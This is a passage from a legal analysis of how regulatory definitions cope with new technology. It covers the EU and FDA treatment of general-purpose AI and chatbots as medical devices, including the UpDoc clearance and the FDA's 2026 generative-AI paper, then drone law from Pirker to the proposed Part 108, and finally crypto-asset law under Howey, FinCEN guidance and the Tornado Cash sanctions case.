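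Lawyers and doctors disagree about when the rules apply to general AI tools. Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, warn that the certification rules may apply if doctors use these tools for medical purposes their makers did not intend. That is hard to reconcile with the preamble. Khan and Saeed say that the product's role matters, so a model that does administrative work may have only transparency duties under the EU's AI Act, but the same model becomes regulated device software when it produces clinical advice about a particular patient. A company that builds a product on someone else's model and gives it a medical purpose takes on the legal duties itself.

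Once a manufacturer states a medical purpose, Europe regulates more software than the United States. The leading case is *Snitem and Philips France*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2017. It concerned a hospital program that used a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that such a program is a device even though it does not act in or on the human body. In the United States, a similar program could qualify for the decision support exemption if it met the four conditions.

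Rule 11 of the European regulation then determines how strictly the law treats the software:

| Possible result of a decision based on the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Any diagnostic or therapeutic decision, unless a row below applies | IIa |
| Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb |
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |

An officially designated body must assess software in any of these classes before it is sold, and Agkatsev and colleagues report that almost all commercial AI devices in European radiology are in class IIa or higher. The rule works for a program that measures tumours, because its maker knows which decisions the measurements inform. A general-purpose model might advise on both a rash and a suspected stroke, so its maker would have to assume the highest class or restrict what the model will discuss.

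The EU has revised its guidance on these questions but kept the same test. Under MDCG 2019-11, which its Medical Device Coordination Group updated in June 2025, software qualifies as a device if it does more than store, transmit or search data, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose. A chatbot that interprets someone's blood test easily meets the first two requirements, so whether it counts as a device still depends on whether it has a medical purpose. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider reform of the device regulation, including a more lenient Rule 11, which would change how strictly device software is regulated more than which software counts as a device.

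### Changes after review

The second assumption is that a device stays as it was when the regulator reviewed it. American rules require a new submission for a major change in a device's intended use, or for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The rule's examples, which FDA (2025) repeats in a letter clearing a diabetes app, are changes in "design, material, chemical composition, energy source, or manufacturing process". These are mostly changes to a physical product, and the manufacturer decides to make them.

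A machine learning program can change much more often, and could in principle learn from every patient. At first, the FDA dealt with this by reviewing fixed algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until the maker releases a new version. As of November 2024, the FDA had approved no device that learns continuously, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health. A fixed algorithm is easier to test, but a maker who must return to the agency for each significant improvement may leave an inferior version in use.

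The compromise is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and changes that stay within the plan need no further submission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The agency could therefore adapt its review to changing software while the definition of a device stayed the same.

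Generative AI fits these plans less well. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that device makers can hardly specify in advance every update to a model, its prompts or the documents it searches. Many device makers also build on another company's model. That company may update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine, which can change how the device behaves even though its maker has done nothing.

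### UpDoc's narrow clearance

UpDoc, the diabetes app in the FDA's letter, uses a language model and still satisfies both assumptions. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. The following June, its maker announced it as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models, a description that McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* attributes to the company.

UpDoc is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, missed doses and symptoms by voice or text, and the app gives instructions that follow the doctor's plan. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles only the conversation, while a locked algorithm calculates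 the dose. The app does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports one that the doctor's plan does not mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* notes that adding a conversational agent did not send UpDoc through the more demanding route for new kinds of device. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* places both products under a regulation for a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a category named for lung tests. The agency relied on usability studies and software documentation and marked clinical studies as not applicable.

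The summary never mentions a language model. UpDoc's approved change plan covers changes such as new languages, new insulin products and new ways to enter data, and every change must preserve the deterministic dosing logic. The plan does not list replacing the language model. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. This contradicts the company's announcement unless the FDA regards the conversation as only an interface to a dose calculator, which would be consistent with how it reviewed the app.

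So UpDoc is a weak precedent for a chatbot that reasons about a patient's illness. Its maker stated a single medical purpose and kept the language model out of the decision that could most directly hurt someone. That is probably good engineering, but the design leaves out most of what people want from a general-purpose model.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for advice on less confined products in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper containing 26 questions. The paper is not guidance, does not change policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to take the actions described.

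The FDA proposes to judge a function's risk on two axes. The first is what the function does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: giving information that does not direct anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on the scale, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department is high. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

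The agency would judge the first axis by substance. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points to conversations that begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. This reasoning would be awkward for the maker of ChatGPT Health, which uses a similar disclaimer, but the FDA applies it only to functions that already count as devices. Covington notes that the agency acknowledges many uses of generative AI in healthcare may fall outside its oversight but does not explain which ones. The agency's paper therefore gives a detailed way to rank the risks of devices but does not help determine whether a chatbot is a device.

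For review before sale, the FDA suggests an approach similar to how the medical profession assesses doctors, since a model cannot be tested on every possible conversation any more than a doctor can be tested on every possible patient. The maker would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on benchmarks chosen from ten areas. These include recognising emergencies, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, and staying within its permitted scope when a user tries to persuade it to leave that scope. A product that refuses too often could also fail. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, using methods that range from testing on past patients' data to a prospective clinical study. One intermediate method is "shadow deployment", in which the product runs in a working clinic but its answers do not affect anyone's care.

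Lenz considers much of this ordinary verification and validation under new names. A more serious criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how makers should specify what an open-ended product is supposed to do, even though a pass mark has to be based on that specification. This gap is connected to the first assumption, because a conventional device's stated purpose supplies much of its specification.

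The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, strongly favours the trade, since a study before sale tests one frozen version while monitoring can catch later failures. Lenz is more doubtful that it will happen. The FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but in Lenz's experience has been reluctant to make it, and the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. The agency is already trying something similar in a small pilot called TEMPO, which, according to MedTech Dive, exempts participants from authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

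### What the comments disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. One dispute is over who should be responsible for the products. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This position conflicts somewhat with the decision support exemption, which relies on doctors to check the software's advice.

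Business groups are more concerned that the risk grid could become a new classification system without any change in the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a guide to managing risk and gathering evidence, but argues that existing law should still determine a device's class and its route to market. The Chamber warns that if a small difference in how a maker characterises a product greatly changed its legal burden, makers would design around the boundary instead of the risk. It also wants tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency", and objects to treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. The FDA is considering doing so because patients may be less able than professionals to tell when an answer is wrong.

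Some of this disagreement predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in January 2025 AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, was arguing that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

People also disagree about the question the FDA left out. The Chamber wants the agency to establish that a function meets the statutory definition before placing it on the grid, and to confirm that neither the use of generative AI nor a clinical setting is decisive. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight whether or not their makers market them for health. The FDA could provide some of that oversight by giving more weight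 to design and actual use when it judges intent. Covering chatbots with no medical purpose at all would require a different criterion for regulation, and probably an act of Congress.

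## Drones: "aircraft", "model aircraft" and the pilot's line of sight

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its maker's stated purpose. American aviation law has used other criteria, and small drones have tested three of them. A statute dating from 1958 defines an "aircraft" by the fact that it flies, and this definition is still in force and works tolerably well. A 2012 statute defined a "model aircraft" largely by how and why its owner flew it. Congress repealed that provision after less than seven years. A 2016 rule lets people fly small drones routinely only if the pilot can see them, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, has spent years working on an alternative to that requirement.

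### Pirker and the flying wing

On 17 October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a Ritewing Zephyr, a remote-controlled wing, around the University of Virginia campus. A communications firm was paying him for photographs and video. The Zephyr weighed about two kilograms, had a list price of $130 and carried a camera that sent him live pictures. The FAA alleged that he flew it under a crane, through a tunnel with vehicles in it, and straight at a person on the pavement, who had to dodge. It ordered him to pay $10,000 for operating an aircraft in a careless or reckless way that endangered life or property.

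Pirker replied that the Zephyr was not an aircraft. Federal law defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in ...", and the FAA's regulations use a similar definition. The case went to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties. The NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) consists of two decisions with opposite results.

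In March 2014 an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, dismissed the FAA's case. He noted that the FAA had always written about "model aircraft" as a separate class. In 1981 it had published safety advice for them and called compliance voluntary, and it had never required hobbyists to get the registration and airworthiness certificates that other aircraft need. If the definition of "aircraft" included everything that flies, he reasoned, the FAA could apply its rules to someone who threw a paper aeroplane or a balsa wood glider, a result he called "risible".

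The full NTSB reversed that decision in November. It admitted that the definitions were "as broad as they are clear", but found nothing in them about size or having a person on board. Pirker argued that people use an aircraft by riding in it. The Board answered that someone on the ground who takes photographs with a drone, or simply enjoys flying it, is using it too. It also credited Congress with foresight, because the 1958 version covered contrivances "now known or hereafter invented" when drones were still mostly science fiction. The Board then sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly.

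The Board had the better reading of the statute, because an agency does not change what Congress wrote by leaving some aircraft alone for thirty years. Geraghty's stronger argument was about fairness, since a hobbyist who read the 1981 advice would reasonably have concluded that the FAA's binding rules did not apply to hobbyists. The Board thought the advice gave a reasonable reader enough warning that the FAA cared about dangerous flying, which seems generous to the FAA.

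### What such a broad definition costs

The Board never dealt directly with the paper aeroplane. The rule that Pirker was accused of breaking would rarely apply to one, because it forbids only flying that endangers life or property. Other duties have no such limit. Federal law requires the owner of an aircraft to register it before anyone flies it, so a literal reading would require registration even for a toy glider.

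The FAA has avoided that result by other means. It has separate rules for kites, moored balloons and unmanned rockets, which are still legally aircraft. For models, it relied on not enforcing the general rules. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. recorded the FAA's position that its long failure to regulate recreational models was a matter of enforcement discretion and never depended on the meaning of "aircraft". The court did not decide whether this account was correct.

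The definition has lasted partly because regulations and FAA practice separate airliners from toys. People can learn very little from the definition about which rules apply to them. They also depend on the agency's restraint, which can end without any change in the statute. In 2012, hobbyists got the firmer protection they wanted.

### A definition suited to club flying

Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft with three characteristics: it was capable of sustained flight in the atmosphere, its operator flew it within visual line of sight, and the flight was for hobby or recreational purposes. The section then barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the flight met five conditions:

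- it was strictly for hobby or recreation;
- the operator followed a community-based set of safety guidelines, within the programme of a nationwide organisation;
- the aircraft weighed no more than 55 pounds (25 kg), with an exception for larger models that such an organisation had certified;
- it gave way to manned aircraft and did not interfere with them;
- the operator gave notice to the airport and its control tower before flying within five miles.

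The FAA could still take action against anyone who endangered other air traffic.

These conditions describe a club hobby. The FAA's example of a nationwide organisation was the Academy of Model Aeronautics. Model flying used to take practice and open space, and a beginner usually needed help from an experienced flyer. Even for Pirker's cheap wing, the specification sheet recommends an intermediate or advanced pilot and a flying area at least the size of a football field. An exemption for hobbyists therefore applied mostly to people who had some skill and flew away from crowds, although the definition of a model aircraft required neither.

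The camera drones that sold widely in the following years removed the need for both. Sensors measure the drone's tilt and position, and a small computer adjusts the motors many times a second to keep it steady. If the owner lets go of the controls, it hovers. A beginner can fly one from a back garden on the day it arrives, and the camera is a reason to fly it over houses, beaches and sporting events rather than an empty field. Yet the owner still flies for fun and can keep the drone in sight, so the drone fits every part of the 2012 definition. The exemption had the same weakness as the twenty-key limit in the key-copying example, because a new machine let far more people meet its terms.

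*DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations* (Spivak and Deeks, 2017) quotes a Washington Post count of 836,577 registrations in the FAA's system, 764,830 of them by hobbyists. It also mentions drones over sporting events and one that crashed over the White House fence in 2015.

The hobby test was a weak guide to danger. In explaining its 2016 drone rule, the FAA said it saw no difference in safety risk between recreational flights and others. A drone flown for fun hits just as hard when it falls as one flown for pay. The test made more sense as a rough way to identify club members.

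### Registration, a lawsuit and two repairs

In December 2015 the FAA required people to register small unmanned aircraft, including those they flew for fun. Owners had to give their name and addresses, pay $5 and mark each drone with a number. The penalties for failing to register included up to three years in prison. The rule applied only to aircraft weighing more than 250 grams. Without that threshold, the word "aircraft" would have covered paper aeroplanes and the smallest toys.

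John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued the FAA without a lawyer and won most of his case. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the D.C. Circuit that Congress had forbidden any rule regarding model aircraft and that the FAA's registration rule was one. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he added. The FAA had argued that the law already required owners to register every aircraft, and that it was merely ending its enforcement discretion for models. The court disagreed because the rule created a new registration process, a fee and penalties for people who previously had no obligations to the FAA. It acknowledged that registration might improve safety, but left it to Congress to decide whether to amend the ban. Spivak and Deeks thought the case was somewhat closer than Kavanaugh suggested, because the FAA has the power to act against dangerous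 flying, but they concluded that the court was probably right.

The 2017 opinion quotes the ban without its five conditions, which makes the exemption look wider than it was. A camera drone buyer who had never heard of the Academy of Model Aeronautics might well have failed the condition about community guidelines. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, an unsuccessful challenge to the 2016 drone rule, the D.C. Circuit explained that the registration rule had been unlawful because it applied to all model aircraft, including those that met the conditions. The FAA could regulate model aircraft that did not meet them. In August 2017 the court had already refused to hold the agency in contempt for continuing to apply registration to those aircraft.

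It was hard to say how many hobbyists met the conditions because the meaning of some conditions was unsettled. The FAA published an interpretation in 2014, received more than 33,000 comments on it, and was still considering them in July 2018. A more carefully worded registration rule might have survived in court, but each owner would have had to work out whether flying alone in a park was "within the programming" of a national club.

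Before anyone resolved this, Congress restored the registration rule in the defence authorisation act of December 2017, just under seven months after the court's decision of 19 May. Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer who had taken part in the litigation, quotes the provision as taking effect "on the date of enactment". In October 2018 Congress repealed section 336. The new exception for recreational flying requires hobbyists to register their drones and pass a safety test.

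The repair took seven months when counted from the court's decision, which is the shortest measure. The definition had started to fail before December 2015, when the FAA thought the problem serious enough to make a rule. Congress restored that rule 24 months after the FAA made it. About 10 months later, Congress repealed section 336, which had been in force for about 80 months.

Even 24 months is quick for a legislature. The court's decision probably helped, because it exposed the gap publicly on a particular day, which seldom happens when a definition lapses. The remedy was also easy. The FAA had already written the registration rule and was running the website, so Congress needed little more than a sentence in a bill about something else to restore the rule.

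### A pilot who can see the drone

Part 107, the 2016 rule that Taylor failed to overturn, covers unmanned aircraft under 55 pounds, except the models that section 336 then protected. It spared operators of the aircraft it covers from the older regulations, which did not distinguish between manned and unmanned aircraft. According to the D.C. Circuit, the FAA feared that those regulations could place an "undue burden" on small drones. Part 107 instead requires a remote pilot certificate and sets a few operating limits.

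One of those limits is that the pilot must keep the drone within visual line of sight. This is not strictly part of a definition. The statutory definition of an unmanned aircraft depends only on whether a person on board could intervene directly, so it would cover a drone that nobody was controlling. But the line-of-sight rule determines which flights Part 107 routinely permits, and it relies on a human pilot watching the drone, a role the drafters had good reason to take for granted in 2016.

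The FAA was concerned that the operator of a drone cannot look out of a cockpit window to see and avoid other aircraft, and may lose control of the drone. Watching from the ground helps with both problems, because a person can spot an approaching helicopter and bring the drone down, or notice that it has started to drift.

Since then machines have become able to do much of this. A drone can follow a planned route by satellite positioning and return by itself if it loses its radio link. It can pick up the position signals that many manned aircraft broadcast, and cameras or radar can detect some that don't. Sight is now one of several ways to guide a drone and avoid other aircraft, and an observer who sees a drone as a distant speck may badly misjudge its distance from a helicopter. These capabilities don't prove that a given drone is safe when nobody can see it.

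Much of the demand is for flights beyond the pilot's view. A company that delivers parcels or inspects a pipeline gains little from a drone if an employee has to follow it along the route. Part 107's line-of-sight requirement is over-inclusive because it forbids flights that could be safe along with unsafe ones. This requirement was harder to replace than other parts of the rule, which the FAA did relax. For example, a 2021 amendment allowed certain flights over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*.

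### Waivers as a stopgap

Part 107 lets the FAA waive the line-of-sight limit for an operator who shows that a proposed flight can be safe without it. Unlike enforcement discretion, a waiver is a formal permission for one operator, usually with conditions, and the rule stays in force for everyone else.

Operators came to depend on waivers. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, reports that approvals for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) rose by 88% in a year. AUVSI says the "patchwork" of waivers and exemptions made some innovative uses possible but was hard to scale up and left companies and public agencies uncertain. The association has an obvious interest in looser rules, and the growth rate is hard to interpret without the starting number. Still, a rapid rise in the number of exceptions a regulator grants to the same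 limit is good evidence that the limit no longer separates safe flights from dangerous ones.

Waivers have an advantage over the exemptions for medical software and model aircraft, because a company that wants one has to describe the aircraft, the route and the precautions. The FAA could therefore see the demand for longer flights in its own files and learn from the early flights before writing a general rule. But the agency had spent more than four years on rules for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight when it published a proposal in August 2025, according to the aviation magazine FLYING.

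### What Part 108 would put in place of the pilot's eyes

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), the proposal for a new Part 108, calls its regulations "performance-based", meaning they set results for operators and manufacturers to achieve and leave the method more open. The main limits, according to Roberson, Inman and Yepez's *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (2025), are 400 feet above the ground and 1,320 pounds including the payload, which is 24 times the Part 107 weight limit. The drones could not carry people. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) says that Part 107 would continue to govern small drones within sight.

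| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 55 pounds | Up to 1,320 pounds |
| Distance from the operator | Within sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver | Beyond sight |
| Who answers for the flight | A certified remote pilot | Mainly the operating company |
| How the drone avoids other aircraft | A person watches | Mostly electronic signals and automated services |

Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes a move from certifying individual pilots to holding the company responsible for its staff. An "operations supervisor" would oversee the operation, and a "flight coordinator" would have what Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* calls "tactical oversight" of the aircraft. One coordinator could monitor several drones at once, with only limited means of intervening, because the drones are supposed to fly themselves.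 FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that the FAA would accept aircraft designs based on industry standards instead of certifying them case by case, and that separate companies would provide automated data services to help prevent collisions.

This fits current drones much better than Part 107 does, but it still assumes a person oversees the flight. If companies run large fleets in which software also handles the monitoring, requiring a flight coordinator could become as awkward as requiring a pilot to keep a parcel drone in view.

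Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to give way to drones under the proposed rule. They would keep priority near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the proposal in effect relies on aircraft to transmit their position instead of on a pilot to see them. Some light aircraft have no transmitter, so their pilots would have to avoid small drones that they may not see in time.

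Pilots objected strongly. FLYING reports that they thought the proposal favoured the drone industry, made traditional aviation riskier and relaxed the training of drone operators. Within the drone industry, the delivery company DroneUp opposes abolishing the remote pilot and calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous new term. It also opposes giving drones priority over aircraft without transmitters, and would prefer to require a transmitter on every crewed aircraft. That would make the assumption behind the proposal true, though aircraft owners would have to pay for it, and it seems safer than a priority rule that relies on pilots to notice drones.

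The FAA received more than a million comments, and in January 2026 it reopened the comment period on transmitters and right of way. According to Ryan, a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between manned and unmanned aircraft.

*Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent its final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations, on 10 July 2026. The text was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether the objections had changed it. A 2024 statute required the agency to issue the rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026, but the rule was still under review on 3 December. More than ten years after the FAA adopted Part 107, companies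 still generally needed special permission to fly a small drone out of its pilot's sight.

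## Crypto-assets: financial laws that assume someone is in charge

Much financial law relies on a firm that stands between the people in a transaction, just as Part 107 relies on a pilot who can see the drone. A bank or stockbroker knows its customers, keeps records and can refuse a payment, so legislatures have placed many duties on such firms. Crypto-assets are digital tokens that people can hold and transfer without such a firm. Four terms have largely determined which American financial laws apply to them: "investment contract", "money transmitter", "property" and "broker". The terms mostly work when a company runs the service but are much harder to apply to a program that nobody controls.

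### Tokens without a bank, then programs without an operator

Before bitcoin, electronic money was an entry in an institution's accounts. If Ana paid Ben $50, her bank lowered her balance and made sure she did not spend the same $50 twice, and his bank raised his balance. In bitcoin, which began operating in 2009, a network of computers does this work. Each computer keeps a copy of a shared ledger, the blockchain, and follows the same rules for adding to it. No company issues bitcoins or owns the ledger, and anyone who has the secret key to some coins can send them to anyone else.

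A second capability shift came with Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015 on which people can publish programs as well as transfer coins. These programs, known as smart contracts, can hold tokens and pay them out under conditions written in their code. One common kind holds a stock of two tokens and swaps one for the other at a price set by a formula, so users can trade without handing their tokens to an exchange company. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) distinguishes mutable smart contracts, which a person or group manages and can change, from immutable ones, which nobody can alter or remove, including the people who wrote them.

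Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is trading and lending through such programs. Much of it is less decentralised than the name suggests. A program may run by itself while a company operates the website most people use to reach it, or a few developers may keep the power to change the code. Many crypto owners also use companies such as Coinbase, which hold customers' coins much as a bank holds money.

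Older financial laws depend on somebody to carry out the duties they create. Securities law requires issuers to describe their investments truthfully. Money-laundering law requires financial institutions to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and tax law requires brokers to report sales. A sanctions order works mainly because banks freeze the accounts it covers. Supervising a few thousand firms is far cheaper than watching millions of customers, but it works only if the customers need the firms.

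### "Investment contract": a token sale and a resale

The Securities Act of 1933 lists "investment contract" as a type of security but does not define it. The Supreme Court supplied a test in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* in 1946. The company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to visitors from other states, and a related company offered to tend the trees and share out the profits. The Court treated the two offers together as a security, even though the buyers received land. As the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) summarises the test, an investment contract involves an investment of money, in a common enterprise, with an expectation of profits derived from the efforts of others. Anyone who offers a security to the public must register the offer with the SEC and publish detailed disclosures, unless an exemption applies.

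This definition is based on function, so it can apply to a token as well as to an orange grove. In 2017 the SEC applied it to The DAO, an unincorporated organisation that had sold its own tokens, and concluded that the tokens were securities.

Suppose a start-up sells tokens at $1 each to pay for a file-storage network it has not built yet. It tells buyers that its engineers will finish the network and that demand for storage will push up the tokens' price. Ana buys 1,000 tokens and, a year later, sells them on an online exchange to Ben, who cannot tell who the seller is.

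| Element of the *Howey* test | The start-up sells to Ana | Ana sells to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes, $1,000 goes to the start-up | Ben pays, but the money goes to Ana |
| Common enterprise | Probably, since the start-up pools the buyers' money | Disputed, since Ben adds nothing to the pool, though his tokens rise and fall with everyone else's |
| Profits from the efforts of others | Yes, the price depends on the engineers | Depends on which promises Ben relied on and whether any work remains |

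The first sale is fairly easy to classify, but trial judges have disagreed about transactions like the second. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that the company Ripple had sold investment contracts when it sold its XRP token directly to institutions, but not when it sold XRP anonymously through exchanges, because those buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple or another seller. Less than three weeks later Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same New York court, rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, because the company's public promises had reached both kinds of buyer. In 2024 one judge let the SEC pursue Coinbase over its customers' trades, while another dismissed the agency's claim about resales of a token issued by the exchange Binance. No appeals court settled the question, because the SEC dropped the Coinbase and Binance cases in 2025 and the Ripple appeals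 ended the same year.

Rakoff's reading fits the third element better. Ben can rely on the start-up's engineers no matter who receives his $1,000. But someone who bought a strip of Howey's grove and later resold it without the service contract would have been selling only land. The judges' underlying disagreement is about whether the issuer's promises still come with a token when it is resold.

The SEC gave its own answer in a March 2026 interpretation, joined by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator. Chapman's *No Longer the Securities and Everything Commission* (2026) explains that the SEC now tests the transaction rather than the token. A token that is not itself a security can still be subject to an investment contract if its issuer sells it with promises of essential managerial work, and Davis Polk notes that trades in the token are then securities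 transactions. According to McDermott's *SEC issues interpretation on crypto asset regulation*, the token can separate from the investment contract once the issuer has done the promised work or clearly never will. Under this interpretation, Ben's purchase is a securities transaction if buyers can still reasonably expect the start-up to finish the network, but not if the start-up has already finished it or has plainly given up.

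A failed project can leave securities law even though its buyers have probably lost money, since a defunct start-up cannot make useful disclosures. McDermott points out that the issuer may remain liable for fraud. The interpretation also has a category for "digital commodities", which the SEC does not regard as securities. Cahill's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* says their value depends on the programmed operation of a working crypto system and on supply and demand, not on the work of essential managers.

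The interpretation makes the test more orderly, but the test is still hard to apply. Davis Polk expects market participants to struggle to compile every promise that an issuer, its affiliates and its promoters have made, and to judge which ones gave buyers a reasonable expectation of profit. An anonymous buyer on an exchange would find both tasks especially difficult. The SEC acknowledges that *Howey* remains binding precedent, so a court can still disagree with the agency's interpretation, and a later commission could replace it.

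### "Money transmitter": who can move the funds

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the money-laundering rules for money transmitters. Its regulation covers a business that accepts "currency, funds, or other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and transmits it to another person or place by any means. FinCEN added "other value that substitutes for currency" in 2011, which made it easier to apply the definition to bitcoin without amending it.

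In 2013 FinCEN published guidance that divides people who deal in virtual currency into three groups. Users, who obtain it to buy goods or services, are not money transmitters. Exchangers trade it as a business for dollars or other virtual currencies, and administrators issue a currency and can withdraw it from circulation. Both are generally money transmitters. Bitcoin has no administrator, but this hardly mattered at the time, because most people needed an exchanger to turn dollars into bitcoins. The exchanger had to register, identify its customers and report suspicious transactions.

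By 2019 many services helped people hold or move tokens without taking control of them, and FinCEN issued further guidance. Under this guidance, the status of a company that provides a wallet, the software in which people keep their keys, depends on who owns the funds, where they are stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the provider has total independent control. A company that holds its customers' keys and moves coins on their instructions is a money transmitter. A company that only supplies software is not, if the users keep the keys on their own devices. Some wallets need two keys for each payment. A provider that holds just one of them, and does nothing more, is not a money transmitter either, because it cannot move the money alone.

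Control of funds is a sensible trigger because someone who can stop a payment can also be expected to check it. FinCEN's guidance is less convincing on programs. In it, FinCEN compares a blockchain application to a cash-for-crypto kiosk and says that if the application accepts and transmits value, the definition can apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. But an immutable program may not have an owner who can register with FinCEN, as a kiosk does, and the program itself cannot file a report or interview a customer.

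The criminal law against unlicensed money transmission is worded differently and covers transferring funds for the public "by any and all means". Prosecutors used it against Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, which pools users' coins so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. In 2024 the trial judge ruled that the offence does not require control of the funds. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Later that month a senior Justice Department official announced that the department would not approve new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software if the accused had no custody or control of users' assets. A developer without control of users' funds may therefore not count as a money transmitter under FinCEN's guidance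 but still be open to charges under the criminal statute, except where the department's policy rules them out.

### "Property": *Van Loon* and a program nobody owns

The clearest ruling on a program without an operator also concerned Tornado Cash. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which carries out these sanctions, added Tornado Cash, including 37 smart contracts, to its sanctions list in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used the service to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The designation barred Americans from dealing with those contracts.

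Six Tornado Cash users sued, including a man who had used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) lists their three arguments: Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, the immutable contracts were not property, and Tornado Cash could not have an interest in them. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in New Orleans decided the case on the second argument.

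As Willett recounts, Tornado Cash's developers could at first change the code of the pools that mix users' coins. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, making at least twenty contracts permanently unalterable. Holders of a Tornado Cash token could still vote on some optional features, but not on the pools.

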